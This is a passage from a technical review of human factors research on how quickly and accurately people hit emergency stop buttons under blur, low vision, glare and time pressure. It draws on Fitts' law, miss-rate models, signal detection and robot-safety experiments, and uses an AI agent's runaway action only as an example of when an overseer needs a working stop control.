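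The result for movement time deserves less weight than the result for preparation. Some of the sharp targets were only about 6 millimetres wide after the adjustment. By Fitts' law, these were about 0.7 bits harder than the 10-millimetre targets, yet the volunteers reached them just as quickly. They may have aimed for the centre and ignored the edges. Since a real reduction in size had no effect on movement time, the task was unlikely to reveal any effect of blur on the last part of the movement.

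A delay of 36 to 58 milliseconds is small compared with the hundreds of milliseconds that strong blur added to the students' clicks. The students' times already included any delay in starting, so the formula's estimates don't need to be increased to account for it. The delay suggests that the nearly constant reaction times Fitts and Peterson found depend on people seeing the target clearly.

### Low contrast and moving targets

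Blurring an object also lowers its contrast, so an apparent effect of blur may really be an effect of low contrast. Schroeger, Tolentino-Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of visual blur and contrast on spatial and temporal precision*, tested the two separately. Forty-two people watched a white ball, 4.9 centimetres across, fly in an arc over a large touchscreen. The ball disappeared 0.3 to 1.1 seconds before it would have reached a line at the bottom, and they had to tap the line where and when it would land. Another 42 people did the same task with a sharp ball at five levels of contrast, including some chosen to match the loss of contrast that blur had caused.

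Blur made the taps less consistent in both place and timing, mainly at the strongest level, which also reduced the ball's contrast with the background from 95 to 46 percent. Lowering the contrast of a sharp ball, even to 34 percent, had no systematic effect, so the inconsistency came from the loss of sharpness. In the study of blurred targets, Roberts and colleagues also found that lowering contrast from 100 to 30 percent changed neither the time people took to start moving nor the time they took to complete the movement.

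Contrast could still matter for a stop button. Schroeger and colleagues point out that 34 percent contrast is far above the level at which people stop seeing an object, and other researchers have tested contrasts as low as 6 percent. A pale grey button on a white background could be much fainter than anything in these two studies, and an operator with reduced sensitivity to contrast would find it fainter still.

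Intercepting a ball also demands more than pressing a stationary button. It resembles the overseer's task only when the target moves, as a "stop" link beside scrolling text would. For stationary targets, people seem to tolerate mild blur well. Schroeger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which slightly defocused lenses did not impair golf putts or basketball free throws. Even cricketers, who face a moving ball, hit it as often as usual with contact lenses that were off by one or two dioptres, and did worse only at three.

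One explanation for this tolerance is that people adapt to mild blur within a few minutes. Schroeger and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work and did not test it. If it is right, an operator may do worst just after a projector slips out of focus or a pair of glasses breaks. The students in the clicking experiment did all their trials at one blur level before starting the next, with a practice round first, so their times may understate the effect of sudden blur.

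### Glare and darkness

Reflections on a screen reduce contrast unevenly and can hide a button completely. Tomihari and colleagues looked for experiments on pointing under glare or poor lighting and found none, but they cite two related studies. In one, people reading documents on a screen with glare fixed their eyes on the text more often and blinked less. In the other, people searching a projected picture in an overly bright room were slower and less accurate. Both results suggest that glare makes an overseer slower to notice a fault and find the button, but neither gives a figure for its effect on hand movement.

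A stop control on a screen stays visible in the dark because the screen supplies its own light, and Roberts and Bennett's volunteers worked in a dark room throughout. But if the lights fail, an operator can't see an unlit button on a machine or their own hand. In the experiment's closest condition, with both cursor and target hidden, reactions were 19 percent slower and landing errors about six times as large.

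### People with impaired sight

Much of the evidence on people with eye disease is more than twenty years old. In *Low vision*, by Jacko, Barreto and colleagues (2000), 25 people used a mouse to find the icon on a screen that matched one they had just seen. Some had full sight and others had age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina, where vision is sharpest. The icons ranged from 9.2 to 58.3 millimetres across.

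Larger icons helped everyone, especially the patients. Neither the background colour nor the number of icons had a significant effect on the movements. When the icons were 9.2 millimetres wide, people with the poorest sight, worse than 20/125, pressed a button marked "Too Small" about 70 percent of the time. Even with the largest icons, performance declined step by step as acuity worsened. Jacko and colleagues asked people to tell icons apart, which is harder than spotting a lone red button. But their smallest icon was nearly twice as wide as the 5-millimetre stop button in the earlier calculations, so some people might not see a button that small well enough to use it, however fast they can move their hands.

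Tomihari and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Scott, Feuer and Jacko, in which 18 patients with macular degeneration each completed 125 tasks using icons. Patients with better acuity were faster and more accurate, but contrast sensitivity best predicted accuracy. An eye test that measures only how small a letter someone can read would therefore miss part of the risk of pressing the wrong thing. Accuracy stopped improving once icons were wider than 23 millimetres, although patients kept getting faster as the icons grew.

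The cause of poor acuity can also matter. Tomihari and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2016) in which people with amblyopia took significantly longer to point at targets on a touchscreen than people with short sight or normal vision. In amblyopia, or lazy eye, the brain did not develop to use the signals from an eye properly. Glasses alone may not correct it, and a blurred picture may not imitate it well.

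*An Empirical Comparison Between the Effects of Normal and Low Vision* (2021) tracked the cursor movements of ten mouse users, some with normal vision and some with low vision. After adjusting for age and general hand control, it found that the first, fast part of the movement was similar in both groups, but the people with low vision were slower in the second part, as they homed in on the target. This fits the theory that blur interferes most with visual correction.

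The same study found that low vision cost more time over longer distances, which the blur formula does not predict. For the 18-pixel button at the strongest blur, the formula gives a delay of 282 milliseconds from 300 pixels away but only 239 from 500. One plausible explanation is that a person with impaired sight may lose track of the cursor over a long distance, though ten people are too few to settle the question.

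That problem is extreme for people with tunnel vision, who see only a small area around the point they are looking at. In *Sunny Pointer*, Ambard (2021) tested six people with glaucoma or retinitis pigmentosa whose remaining visual field extended between 1.25 and 5 degrees from its centre. They knew the target was always in the middle of the screen, but the cursor, a small black cross, started in a different place each time. Some scanned the screen in rows to find it, others in a spiral. The participants took 17 seconds on average to click the target.

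Ambard then drew 128 lines radiating from the cursor across the area in which it could move. The lines showed volunteers which way the cursor lay wherever they looked, and the average time fell to 2.5 seconds. They made a significant difference in every case except when the person with the widest field started with the cursor only 3.5 degrees from the target. That person could probably see both at once. Adding a blur term to Fitts' law cannot account for delays like these, because people spend much of the time finding the cursor. For the same reason, a larger stop button would not help much, but a keyboard shortcut that stops the system would avoid the search.

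### Reaching by feel and memory

Poor eyesight should slow an operator less with a physical button in a fixed place than with a button on a screen. The operator has no cursor to lose track of and can sense where their hand is from their muscles and joints. They can also remember where the button is, as Roberts and Bennett's volunteers remembered a target that had vanished. At the end of the reach, they can feel the button's edge, whereas someone using a blurred screen may be unsure whether the cursor is on the button.

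Roberts and Bennett's procedure relied on this ability. Between attempts the volunteers could not see the cursor, and they returned to the starting point by feeling for a dent in a piece of cardboard. Each did this about 150 times.

Volunteers made large errors when the cursor was hidden, so the sense of where the hand is does not completely replace sight. In the later study, volunteers with a clear view landed about 5 millimetres from the centre of the target. An error five or six times as large would be 25 to 30 millimetres, enough to miss many buttons at the first touch. Reaching directly for a real button is probably easier than steering an unseen cursor with a hidden hand, but an operator in the dark can still expect to grope for it briefly.

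In *The impact of auditory and haptic feedback on computer task performance*, Scott, Jacko and colleagues had 30 patients with macular degeneration and 29 people of similar age without eye disease drag icons across a screen and drop them on a target, with and without signals they could hear or feel. The touch signal improved performance by 46 percent among the patients with the worst acuity and by 17 percent among the people with healthy eyes. For those patients, sound, touch or the two together shortened each task by an average of 4 to 6 seconds. The greater benefit of touch for people with poor sight fits the argument for physical buttons.

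Dragging an icon takes much longer than pressing a button, so the saving in seconds does not apply to a button press. None of these researchers tested the claim directly by having the same people, with equally poor sight, press both a physical button and an on-screen one. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the physical button has an advantage, but the size of that advantage is unknown. The advantage also depends on the operator knowing the panel. A visitor, or someone standing on the unfamiliar side of a machine, has no memory of where the button is.

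## How often does a hurried operator miss?

Fitts' law uses the size of a button to predict how long people need to hit it. In an emergency, the time may be fixed, and what matters is the chance of a miss. For example, if an AI agent is about to delete the next folder, an operator may have half a second to reach the stop button, even if a careful press takes longer. In *An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts' Law*, Wobbrock, Cutrell and colleagues (2008) rearranged the law to predict the chance of a miss. One use they had in mind was checking that buttons are big enough in systems where safety depends on speed.

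### From a movement time to a miss rate

Let t be the time the operator spends moving. Somebody who reaches a small button faster than Fitts' law predicts is moving as if the button were larger. The size that would match their actual speed is the effective width, We. The width adjustment that MacKenzie recommends, which Wobbrock and colleagues credit to Crossman, uses the same idea but works out the effective width from people's misses. Here it comes from the time:

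t = a + b log2(A/We + 1)

Subtracting a, dividing by b and undoing the logarithm gives A/We + 1 = 2^((t − a)/b), so:

We = A/(2^((t − a)/b) − 1)

The less time the operator takes, the larger We becomes and the more widely the presses scatter.

The next step turns this scatter into a miss rate. Wobbrock and colleagues assume that the end points follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the middle of the button. Fitts' law conventionally describes people who miss about 4 percent of the time, and about 4 percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.066 standard deviations from its centre. Half the effective width therefore equals 2.066 standard deviations. The real button extends W/2 to either side of its centre, and in standard deviations that distance is:

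z = 2.066 W/We = 2.066 (W/A)(2^((t − a)/b) − 1)

A press misses if it lands more than z standard deviations from the centre. The error function, erf, gives the share of the curve inside that limit as erf(z/√2), so:

P(miss) = 1 − erf[2.066 (W/A)(2^((t − a)/b) − 1)/√2]

If the operator takes exactly the time that Fitts' law predicts, We equals W and z is 2.066, so the formula gives the expected miss rate of 3.9 percent.

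The derivation assumes that the same a and b describe careful and hasty movements. This assumption becomes doubtful when people take less than about 60 percent of the predicted time, because they have little chance to correct the movement. The bell curve is also an approximation. Yamanaka (2023), who modelled how often mouse users miss rectangular buttons, notes that real end points do not always follow one.

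### Clicking in time with a metronome

To test the formula, Wobbrock and colleagues had sixteen people aged 19 to 41 click back and forth between two vertical bars. The bars were 16, 32 or 64 pixels wide and 192, 320 or 512 pixels apart. The volunteers first clicked at their own pace, which let the researchers work out Fitts' law for each person. A metronome then set the time allowed per click at ten levels, from 40 to 130 percent of the time predicted for that person. A grey border closed in on the bar, a tick sounded when it met in the middle, and the volunteer had to click at the tick as accurately as possible.

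The 28,800 clicks covered 90 combinations of width, distance and pace. The volunteers missed on 21 percent of their clicks overall. The predicted miss rates differed from the observed ones by an average of 3.59 percentage points. Each observed rate is based on about 320 clicks, so chance would account for a gap of one or two points. At 100 percent of the predicted time, the volunteers missed on 5.8 percent of their clicks, somewhat more than the 3.9 percent the formula predicted.

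The test with bars measured only side-to-side accuracy. In *Modeling and predicting pointing errors in two dimensions* (2011), Wobbrock, Jansen and Shinohara repeated it with 21 people and a ring of circles like the one in the blur experiments. They report that the formula explained about 94 or 95 percent of the variation in miss rates, depending on how they measured the scatter.

The formula was less accurate in predicting the separate effects of width and distance. Under Fitts' law, halving the width should increase misses as much as doubling the distance. In the metronome test, misses rose from 12 to 21 to 31 percent as the bars got narrower, but only from 20 to 21 to 24 percent as they got farther apart. Width had the larger effect even after allowing for the larger range of widths tested, since each halving of the width added about 9 percentage points and each doubling of the distance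 about 3. People missed the narrow bars more often even though the metronome gave them more time.

This may be because people use less of a wide target than they could and stray over the edges of a narrow one, an earlier finding that Wobbrock and colleagues cite. For people who have enough time to aim, Yamanaka uses a simpler rule, in which scatter increases with the target's width but does not depend on its distance. Distance starts to matter when people face a time limit or move too fast to correct by sight. Both results favour enlarging a stop button over moving it closer for preventing misses, although the two changes save the same movement time.

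People miss a rectangular button less often when its long side runs along the direction of movement. Yamanaka describes an earlier experiment with side-to-side movements in which people missed 3.1 percent of the time when the target was 30 pixels wide and 60 tall, and 2.2 percent of the time when it was 60 wide and 30 tall.

### Half a second to reach the stop button

Averaged over all the metronome speeds, the constants were a = −84.22 milliseconds and b = 224.61 milliseconds per bit. The negative intercept is the fitted line's value at zero difficulty, well outside the range of the targets. Suppose the cursor is again 300 pixels from the stop button and the operator has 500 milliseconds to move.

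The exponent is (500 + 84.22)/224.61 = 2.601. Two to that power is 6.067, and subtracting 1 leaves 5.067. The effective width is therefore 300/5.067, or about 59.2 pixels, whatever the size of the button. For the 18-pixel button, z = 2.066 × 18/59.2 = 0.628, and the chance of a miss is 53 percent. For the 78-pixel button, z is 2.72 and the chance is 0.6 percent.

| Time to move (ms) | Misses, 18-pixel button | Misses, 36-pixel button | Misses, 78-pixel button |
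|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 78% | 57% | 22% |
| 400 | 67% | 39% | 6% |
| 500 | 53% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 600 | 37% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 700 | 20% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 800 | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 900 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Hesitation also raises the chance of a miss more when the button is small. If an operator has 700 milliseconds to move but hesitates for 200 of them, the chance of missing the small button rises from 20 percent to 53 percent. With the large button, it rises from almost zero to 0.6 percent.

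The 53 percent figure may be too low. With these constants, Fitts' law predicts that reaching the small button takes 846 milliseconds. An operator with 500 milliseconds has 59 percent of that time, just under the level at which correction becomes difficult. The formula also tended to underestimate misses on narrow targets and overestimate them on wide ones, so the real gap between the two buttons is probably larger than the table suggests.

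The predicted miss rate also depends on the constants a and b. Wobbrock and colleagues found that constants measured while people click at an ordinary, careful pace predict misses poorly, and they recommend fitting them to each person over a range of speeds. The constants from the blur experiment, which had no deadline, would give miss rates of 65 percent for the small button and 5 percent for the large one. Both sets of constants also come from people clicking one target after another, whereas an operator makes a single movement to a button they may not have used for months. Wobbrock and colleagues list single movements among the cases still to test.

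### People overrun a time limit

In the formula, t is the time a person actually takes, which may be longer than the time allowed. In *An Intermittent Click Planning Model*, Park and Lee (2020) imposed time limits of 300 to 800 milliseconds. Twelve people clicked a blue circle and then a red one 4.8 or 8.4 millimetres wide and up to 24 centimetres away. If they were too slow, the red circle vanished, but they still had to click where it had been.

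The participants missed 37 percent of the time. They took about 124 percent of the allowed time on average, and Park and Lee counted a late click as a success if it landed in the right place, but a stop command that arrives after the harm has failed. By the formula, an operator who has 500 milliseconds but takes 620 would miss the small button only about 33 percent of the time, but even the hits would come 120 milliseconds too late. The miss rate at the deadline is therefore a lower limit on the chance of failing to stop the system in time.

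The formula by Wobbrock and colleagues explained 95 percent of the variation in Park and Lee's miss rates when t was set to the time people actually took. When Park and Lee fitted it to half of the data, its predictions for the other half were off by an average of 4.86 percentage points, compared with 2.56 for their own model. In Park and Lee's model, a miss is an error of timing. During the last submovement, the person estimates when the cursor will be over the target and plans the click for that moment. A hurried person sees too little of the cursor's approach to estimate this well, and clicks before it arrives or after it has passed.

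This is a plausible account of what goes wrong, but the model's prediction requires a recording of the cursor's last submovement, which a designer choosing a button's size does not have. The formula by Wobbrock and colleagues is more useful for this purpose because it requires only the distance, the width, the time and two constants.

### The cost of a second attempt

A miss is not always fatal, because the operator can try again. Banovic, Grossman and Fitzmaurice (2013), in *The Effect of Time-based Cost of Error in Target-directed Pointing Tasks*, add this to the calculation. If a miss costs an extra time C, including the time for the successful attempt that follows, the average time until the button is pressed is:

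expected time = t + P(miss) × C

Moving faster shortens t but raises P(miss), so the expected total time is lowest at an intermediate speed. Suppose a miss adds one second, because the operator has to realise that nothing has happened, find the cursor and click again. With the metronome constants, the best movement time for the 18-pixel button is about 800 milliseconds, which gives an expected total of 876 milliseconds. Rushing the movement in 500 milliseconds would raise the expected total to 1,030 milliseconds.

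A much longer delay after a miss barely changes the best speed. If a miss adds two seconds, the best movement time is about 870 milliseconds, and if it adds ten seconds, about 955 milliseconds. At that speed, misses are so rare that moving more slowly gains almost nothing.

In a study by Banovic and colleagues, 36 people clicked circles 20, 60 or 100 pixels wide. Their only goal was to finish the study as fast as possible. After a miss, the cursor froze for 0, 3.33 or 6.66 seconds for half of the people, and for 0, 10 or 20 seconds for the rest.

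| Penalty for a miss (s) | Average time to first click (ms) | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first group) | 924 | 3.2% |
| 3.33 | 964 | 1.4% |
| 6.66 | 973 | 1.1% |
| 0 (second group) | 952 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 999 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 1,002 | 0.7% |

Even a 20-second penalty slowed people by only 5 percent, but it halved their misses. The model predicted total times well but miss rates poorly, partly because nearly all the rates were below 5 percent. Without a penalty, people were too careful, moving about 18 percent more slowly than the model's optimum.

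People also judge speed well when delay reduces their reward. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) offered a reward for hitting a target that lost value as time passed, and 13 of 16 people did as well as they could have with the best possible choice of speed. But they had first practised the movement under four time limits. Someone who has never pressed a particular stop button in a hurry has had no chance to learn how fast they can move before they start to miss it.

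Minimising the average time is also the wrong goal when there is a hard deadline. An operator with one second can make a single movement lasting 900 milliseconds and miss the small button about 1 percent of the time. If they rush the first attempt in 500 milliseconds, they will miss more than half the time and have only 500 milliseconds left to notice the miss and correct it. After such a miss, the cursor would be about 18 pixels from the button's centre on average, so the second movement is short and most of the extra time goes on noticing that the first press failed.

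### When accuracy improves more slowly with time

In the formula by Wobbrock and colleagues, a little extra time does a lot of good. Doubling the movement time from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds shrinks the standard deviation of the end points from 14.3 pixels to 2.7. For some movements, however, doubling the time only halves the scatter. This is Schmidt's law, from a 1979 experiment in which Schmidt and colleagues had people aim a stylus at thin lines in time with a metronome:

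standard deviation of the end points = kA/t

Here k is a constant fitted to the measurements. The scatter is proportional to the average speed, A/t, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy is linear instead of logarithmic. *Modeling the Human Visuo-Motor System to Support Remote-Control Operation* gives a version with an added constant and applies it to tasks that require a single aimed movement.

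Meyer and colleagues explain that the straight line fits better when people must make a movement last a set time, such as exactly 200 milliseconds, and end as near as possible to a point. Fitts' law fits better when they must land anywhere inside a region as quickly as they can. People can shift from one pattern to the other as the instructions put more weight on timing or on accuracy.

The metronome test could have fit either law, since it set both a time and a target region. Fitts' law explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the averaged times and Schmidt's law only 60 percent, and the result was the same for movements under 500 milliseconds. Wobbrock and colleagues think this is because they told people to time their clicks to the tick, not their movements, so a mouse user could arrive early, adjust the cursor and then click.

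A stylus gives no such opportunity, because it selects whatever it touches. In one experiment with a stylus and strict timing, the trade-off was linear even though the targets had a width. A hand striking a physical emergency stop is closer to the stylus than to the mouse, so Schmidt's law may describe a hurried blow better. Wobbrock and colleagues suggest building a miss formula on it in the same way. The button's edge is W/2 from its centre, which makes z = Wt/(2kA), and so:

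P(miss) = 1 − erf[Wt/(2√2 kA)]

The two formulas can give very different miss rates. Suppose both put the chance of missing a small button at 53 percent when the operator takes 500 milliseconds. If the operator takes a second, the Fitts' law formula gives less than 0.1 percent, while the Schmidt's law formula still gives 21 percent. Wobbrock and colleagues did not test the Schmidt's law formula, so it isn't safe to assume that a little extra time makes striking a physical button as reliable as clicking a mouse.

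### Blur and a deadline together

No tested model predicts how often an operator will miss when they are hurried and see the button poorly. Tomihari and colleagues found more misses under stronger blur, but they set no deadline and fitted formulas only to movement times. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) describes separate models for time and for misses. One could put the blur-corrected distance and width into the miss formula, but those corrections come from unhurried, successful clicks.

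*Humans Trade Off Viewing Time and Movement Duration to Improve Visuomotor Accuracy* (Battaglia and Schrater, 2007) describes the experiment closest to this situation. Seven people had 1.2 seconds to reach for an invisible target, 2.75 millimetres long, on an arc 8 centimetres away. Dots scattered around the target showed roughly where it was, and more dots appeared until the hand moved. Waiting gave people a better idea of where to aim but left less time to get there.

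Battaglia and Schrater separately measured the error from poor visual information and the error from hasty movement, then added the two variances to predict the scatter in the combined task. The volunteers came close to the best performance possible under this model. They waited longer when the dots were more widely scattered, but the increase was smaller than the model's optimum.

A model of blur under a deadline could reasonably start by adding variances in this way. However, the dots made people unsure where the target was, whereas an operator usually knows where the stop button is. A blurred screen mainly makes it hard to tell whether the cursor has reached the button, and more time to look before moving does little to help with that.

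## How quickly do people hit real emergency stop buttons?

Much of the evidence on physical emergency stops dates from the 1980s and early 1990s, when robots were spreading through factories. Someone had to work within reach of each robot's arm to teach it its task, usually by steering the arm from point to point with a teach pendant, a hand-held control box that often has its own emergency stop. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) cites a Swedish survey of 270 robots that found one accident for every 45 years of robot operation, a slightly higher rate than for industrial presses. Pushing the wrong control was a common cause.

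### Time to contact and time to respond

Helander and colleagues wanted to work out how fast a robot can safely move near a person. They compare two times. The first is the time until the arm reaches the person, which is the distance d between them divided by the arm's speed v:

time to contact = d/v

*Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes a welding plant where operators stood 10 to 20 inches from the welding nozzle to reprogram the robot. At 25 centimetres a second, the American limit for a robot's slow mode, the arm would cross 10 inches in about one second.

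The worker's response time is reaction time plus movement time. Helander and colleagues split it into perceiving the robot's movement, deciding whether to press, and reaching for the button. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, adds the time the robot's controller takes to act and the time the arm takes to brake.

The arm can hit a worker who responds too late. It can also hit a worker who sees the movement in good time but takes it for a normal one. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

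P(risk) = P(late response) + P(wrong decision)

For perception, Helander and colleagues propose a curve:

perception time = I + K × e^(−(λ − δ))

Here λ is a score for how easily the worker can see the movement, and δ is the lowest score at which anyone could be expected to notice it. I is the shortest possible perception time, and K is the extra time needed at that threshold. With their example values, perception takes 300 milliseconds at the threshold and approaches 50 milliseconds as the movement becomes more obvious. It takes 142 milliseconds one point above the threshold and 84 milliseconds two points above. Making a movement easier to see therefore saves the most time when the movement is barely visible.

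The score combines the arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background and the demands of the worker's other task. Helander and colleagues left the weights to later experiments and expected the other task to be the hardest part to fit. The curve is a guess at the shape of the relationship and cannot yet predict a time for a particular robot.

For the reach, they use Welford's version of Fitts' law, which has 0.5 in place of 1 and no intercept:

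movement time = b log2(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the stop button, S is the button's size, and b is about 70 to 120 milliseconds per bit. This part of the model makes predictions that an experiment with real buttons can test.

### Deciding whether to press

Helander and Karwan assume that each person's decision time is constant but differs from other people's. They calculate how often people decide wrongly using signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from similar-looking noise. In the theory, each movement of the arm makes an impression on the worker. Dangerous movements tend to make stronger impressions than safe ones, but the strength of each kind varies along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The worker sets a threshold, called the criterion, and presses the button whenever an impression exceeds it.

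| | Worker presses | Worker does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous movement | Hit | Miss |
| Safe movement | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the worker can tell the movements apart, and Helander and Karwan expected it to rise with the visibility score. A worker who lowers the criterion without changing d′ will miss fewer dangerous movements but cause more needless stops.

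The best criterion depends on how rare dangerous movements are and on what each mistake costs. If p is the share of movements that are dangerous, the worker should press when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one:

β = g × (1 − p)/p

where g is the cost of a needless stop divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose one movement in a hundred is dangerous and a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless stop. Then β is 1, and the criterion lies midway between the two curves. A worker with a d′ of 2 will miss 16 percent of the dangerous movements and stop the robot on 16 percent of the safe ones.

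A supervisor would soon complain about a production line that stopped on every sixth safe movement. Helander and Karwan warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can push the criterion too high. If the worker comes to feel that a needless stop is ten times as bad as before, β rises to 10, which cuts false alarms to 1.6 percent but raises misses to 56 percent.

People follow costs and probabilities less closely than the theory assumes. Helander and Karwan therefore set the actual criterion at mβ + (1 − m), where m is 1 for a person who follows the theory exactly and 0 for one who ignores the costs. With m at one half, a worker under the same pressure would have a criterion of 5.5 and miss 44 percent of dangerous movements. Making the movements easier to tell apart would help more. With a d′ of 3, even a worker who gives in fully to the pressure would miss only 23 percent, with slightly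 fewer false alarms.

The size and position of the button don't affect this calculation, since a worker who thinks the movement is safe never reaches for it. An overseer who wonders whether an odd line in an AI agent's log is a fault faces the same trade-off. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) similarly suggests that, because robot technicians' work takes up much of their attention, whether they notice an unexpected movement at all may matter more than how fast they can react to it.

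### Stopping a robot that overshoots

Helander and colleagues tested one part of the model, the effect of the arm's speed, on nine men aged 20 to 60. The arm moved back and forth between a starting point and a target 20 to 30 times. On three trips, chosen at random, it went past the target, and the man had to hit a palm-sized stop button. Each man had practised on two overruns beforehand.

| Arm speed (cm/s) | Overrun (cm) | Response time (ms) | Time to travel 20 cm (ms) |
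|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 400 | 1,333 |
| 25 | about 7.5 | 310 | 800 |
| 45 | 10.9 | 250 | 444 |

The men responded sooner to a faster arm because they could see sooner that it had gone too far, but this did not make the faster arm safer. If a person's face had been 20 centimetres beyond the target, the men would have had more than 900 milliseconds to spare at the slowest speed and less than 200 at the fastest.

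The three overrun distances are each close to 3.6 centimetres plus the distance the arm travels in 0.16 seconds. If the men recognised an overrun after 3.6 centimetres, they then took only 0.16 seconds to decide and strike the button. That is very little time, so they were probably half expecting each overrun. Between 10 and 15 percent of the trips ended in one, and Helander and Karwan themselves caution that a frequent fault soon stops being unexpected.

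The robot's speed had no such effect on people who felt it start moving instead of watching it overshoot. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, had people rest a hand on a small robot and press a key when it moved. They took 416 milliseconds at 1.6 centimetres a second and 396 milliseconds at ten times that speed. The two studies probably differ because any movement of a stationary robot is a fault, whereas the nine men who watched for overshoot had to tell a bad movement from a good one.

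The fault was much more of a surprise in a 1984 Japanese experiment that Helander and colleagues cite. Eleven people pressed a button on a teach pendant to make a robot arm rise, but the arm came toward them instead. They took an average of 0.53 seconds to stop it. The time two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds, so one standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds, nearly as much as the average. Response times can't be negative, so the spread must come largely from a few very slow responses.

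The two American accounts of this experiment differ on what people did. Helander and colleagues write that people pushed a stop button, but according to the longer report, they released a button already under their finger. If the longer report is right, people didn't have to reach for the button, and they spent nearly all of the 0.53 seconds noticing that the arm was moving the wrong way and deciding to let go.

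Japan's safety association used the slow figure to recommend a teaching speed of 14 centimetres a second. At that speed, a robot arm travels 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds, about as close as a worker's face comes to the robot. At the American limit of 25 centimetres a second, which Helander and colleagues call arbitrary, it would travel 36 centimetres.

### Dim light, divided attention and misplaced trust

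Two later experiments also measured how far the robot arm travels before a person stops it. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision Cost* tested nine men in their twenties and also counted the movements they did not respond to, because pressing late and not pressing at all are separate dangers. *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested five students and four industrial workers under a wider range of conditions.

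A faster robot and a more demanding second task both lengthened the overrun considerably in Beauchamp's experiment. Dim light of 10 lux also lengthened it, but increasing the light beyond 100 lux made no difference. People let the arm travel farther when it began to move at the edge of their vision. Poor light and low contrast seemed to matter more at higher speeds. Helander and colleagues used these factors in their visibility score, and the results support including them, though not the particular curve.

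Based on these measurements, Beauchamp recommended a limit of 17 centimetres a second for work near a robot without a dead-man switch, which stops the machine when the operator lets go. At that speed, the arm takes 1.2 seconds to travel 20 centimetres, compared with 0.8 seconds at the American limit.

A lower speed gives people more time to react only if they keep their distance. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which volunteers stood as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. With the arm moving at 46 centimetres a second, the median distance was 19.5 centimetres, or 0.42 seconds from contact. At 14 centimetres a second, it was 1.3 centimetres, or 0.09 seconds. People trusted the slow arm so much that they left themselves less time than with the fast one, and far less than anyone needs to press a button. The volunteers were students in a university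 laboratory, where they may have assumed that nobody would let the robot hurt them.

Helander and Karwan note that even experienced operators find it hard to tell why a robot has stopped and when they can safely approach it. The robot may have finished its work or broken down, or its program may be waiting for some condition before the next movement.

### A button on a teach pendant

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed how long people took to reach an emergency stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a dummy pendant in the left hand, pressed a touch pad on it with the three middle fingers of the right, and watched a robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit the emergency stop. The timer ran from releasing the pad to pressing the stop, so it excluded the time they took to notice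 the fault and decide to react.

Collins tested mushroom-shaped buttons half an inch and one inch across in ten positions on four surfaces of the pendant. Each man made three stops with every combination of size and position, 60 in all, after 20 practice stops. The table averages the results across the positions on each surface.

| Surface of the pendant | Half-inch button (ms) | One-inch button (ms) |
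|---|---|---|
| Front (3 positions) | 128 | 115 |
| Right side (2) | 146 | 140 |
| Left side (2) | 167 | 153 |
| Top (3) | 166 | 160 |
| All ten positions | 151 | 141 |

Average times for single positions ranged from 110 to 169 milliseconds. The larger button was quicker in all ten positions, by 2 to 17 milliseconds, and about 7 percent quicker overall. Moving the button from the top of the pendant to the front saved about 41 milliseconds, four times as much as doubling its diameter. Positions on the same surface did not differ significantly.

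Collins attributes the advantage of buttons on the front to the path of the hand, which could move more or less straight to them but had to change direction to reach a button on the top or side. Fitts' law has no term for a change of direction, so a designer who knew only the distance and the diameter would miss the larger of the two effects.

### Why doubling the diameter saved so little

The pendant measured roughly 7.5 by 4.5 inches, so 4 inches is a reasonable guess for a typical reach. At that distance, the model by Helander and colleagues gives the half-inch button a difficulty of log2(4/0.5 + 0.5), or 3.09 bits, and the one-inch button a difficulty of 2.17 bits. At 70 to 120 milliseconds per bit, the men should have taken 216 to 370 milliseconds for the small button and 152 to 260 for the large one.

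They took 151 and 141 milliseconds, a saving of 10 milliseconds, but the model predicts a saving of 64 to 110. A wrong guess about the distance can't explain the gap, because the model still predicts a saving of 59 to 102 milliseconds at 2 inches.

Part of the explanation is that the movements were ballistic. All twenty of Collins's averages are below 200 milliseconds, so the men made few or no visual corrections, which account for most of the extra time needed to hit a small target.

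But people usually need a correction to hit a half-inch target from 4 inches away. When Fitts's volunteers tapped half-inch plates 4 inches apart with a stylus, they took 372 milliseconds per tap, more than twice as long as Collins's men. Something must have let the men using the pendant hit the button without correcting their aim.

The width of the hand would have that effect. Unlike a stylus, which touches at a point, a finger hits a button if any part of the fingertip lands on it. If the part of the hand that strikes is F wide, the hand can be off centre by up to (S + F)/2 and still make contact, so the target is in effect S + F wide. Adding the same F to both buttons makes their effective widths proportionally closer. The table shows the model's resulting predictions for a 4-inch reach, using rough sizes for an adult hand.

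| Part of the hand that strikes | Half-inch button (bits) | One-inch button (bits) | Predicted saving (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single point | 3.09 | 2.17 | 64–110 |
| One fingertip, 0.6 inch | 2.05 | 1.58 | 32–56 |
| Three fingers together, 2 inches | 1.07 | 0.87 | 14–24 |
| The palm, 3 inches | 0.72 | 0.58 | 9–16 |
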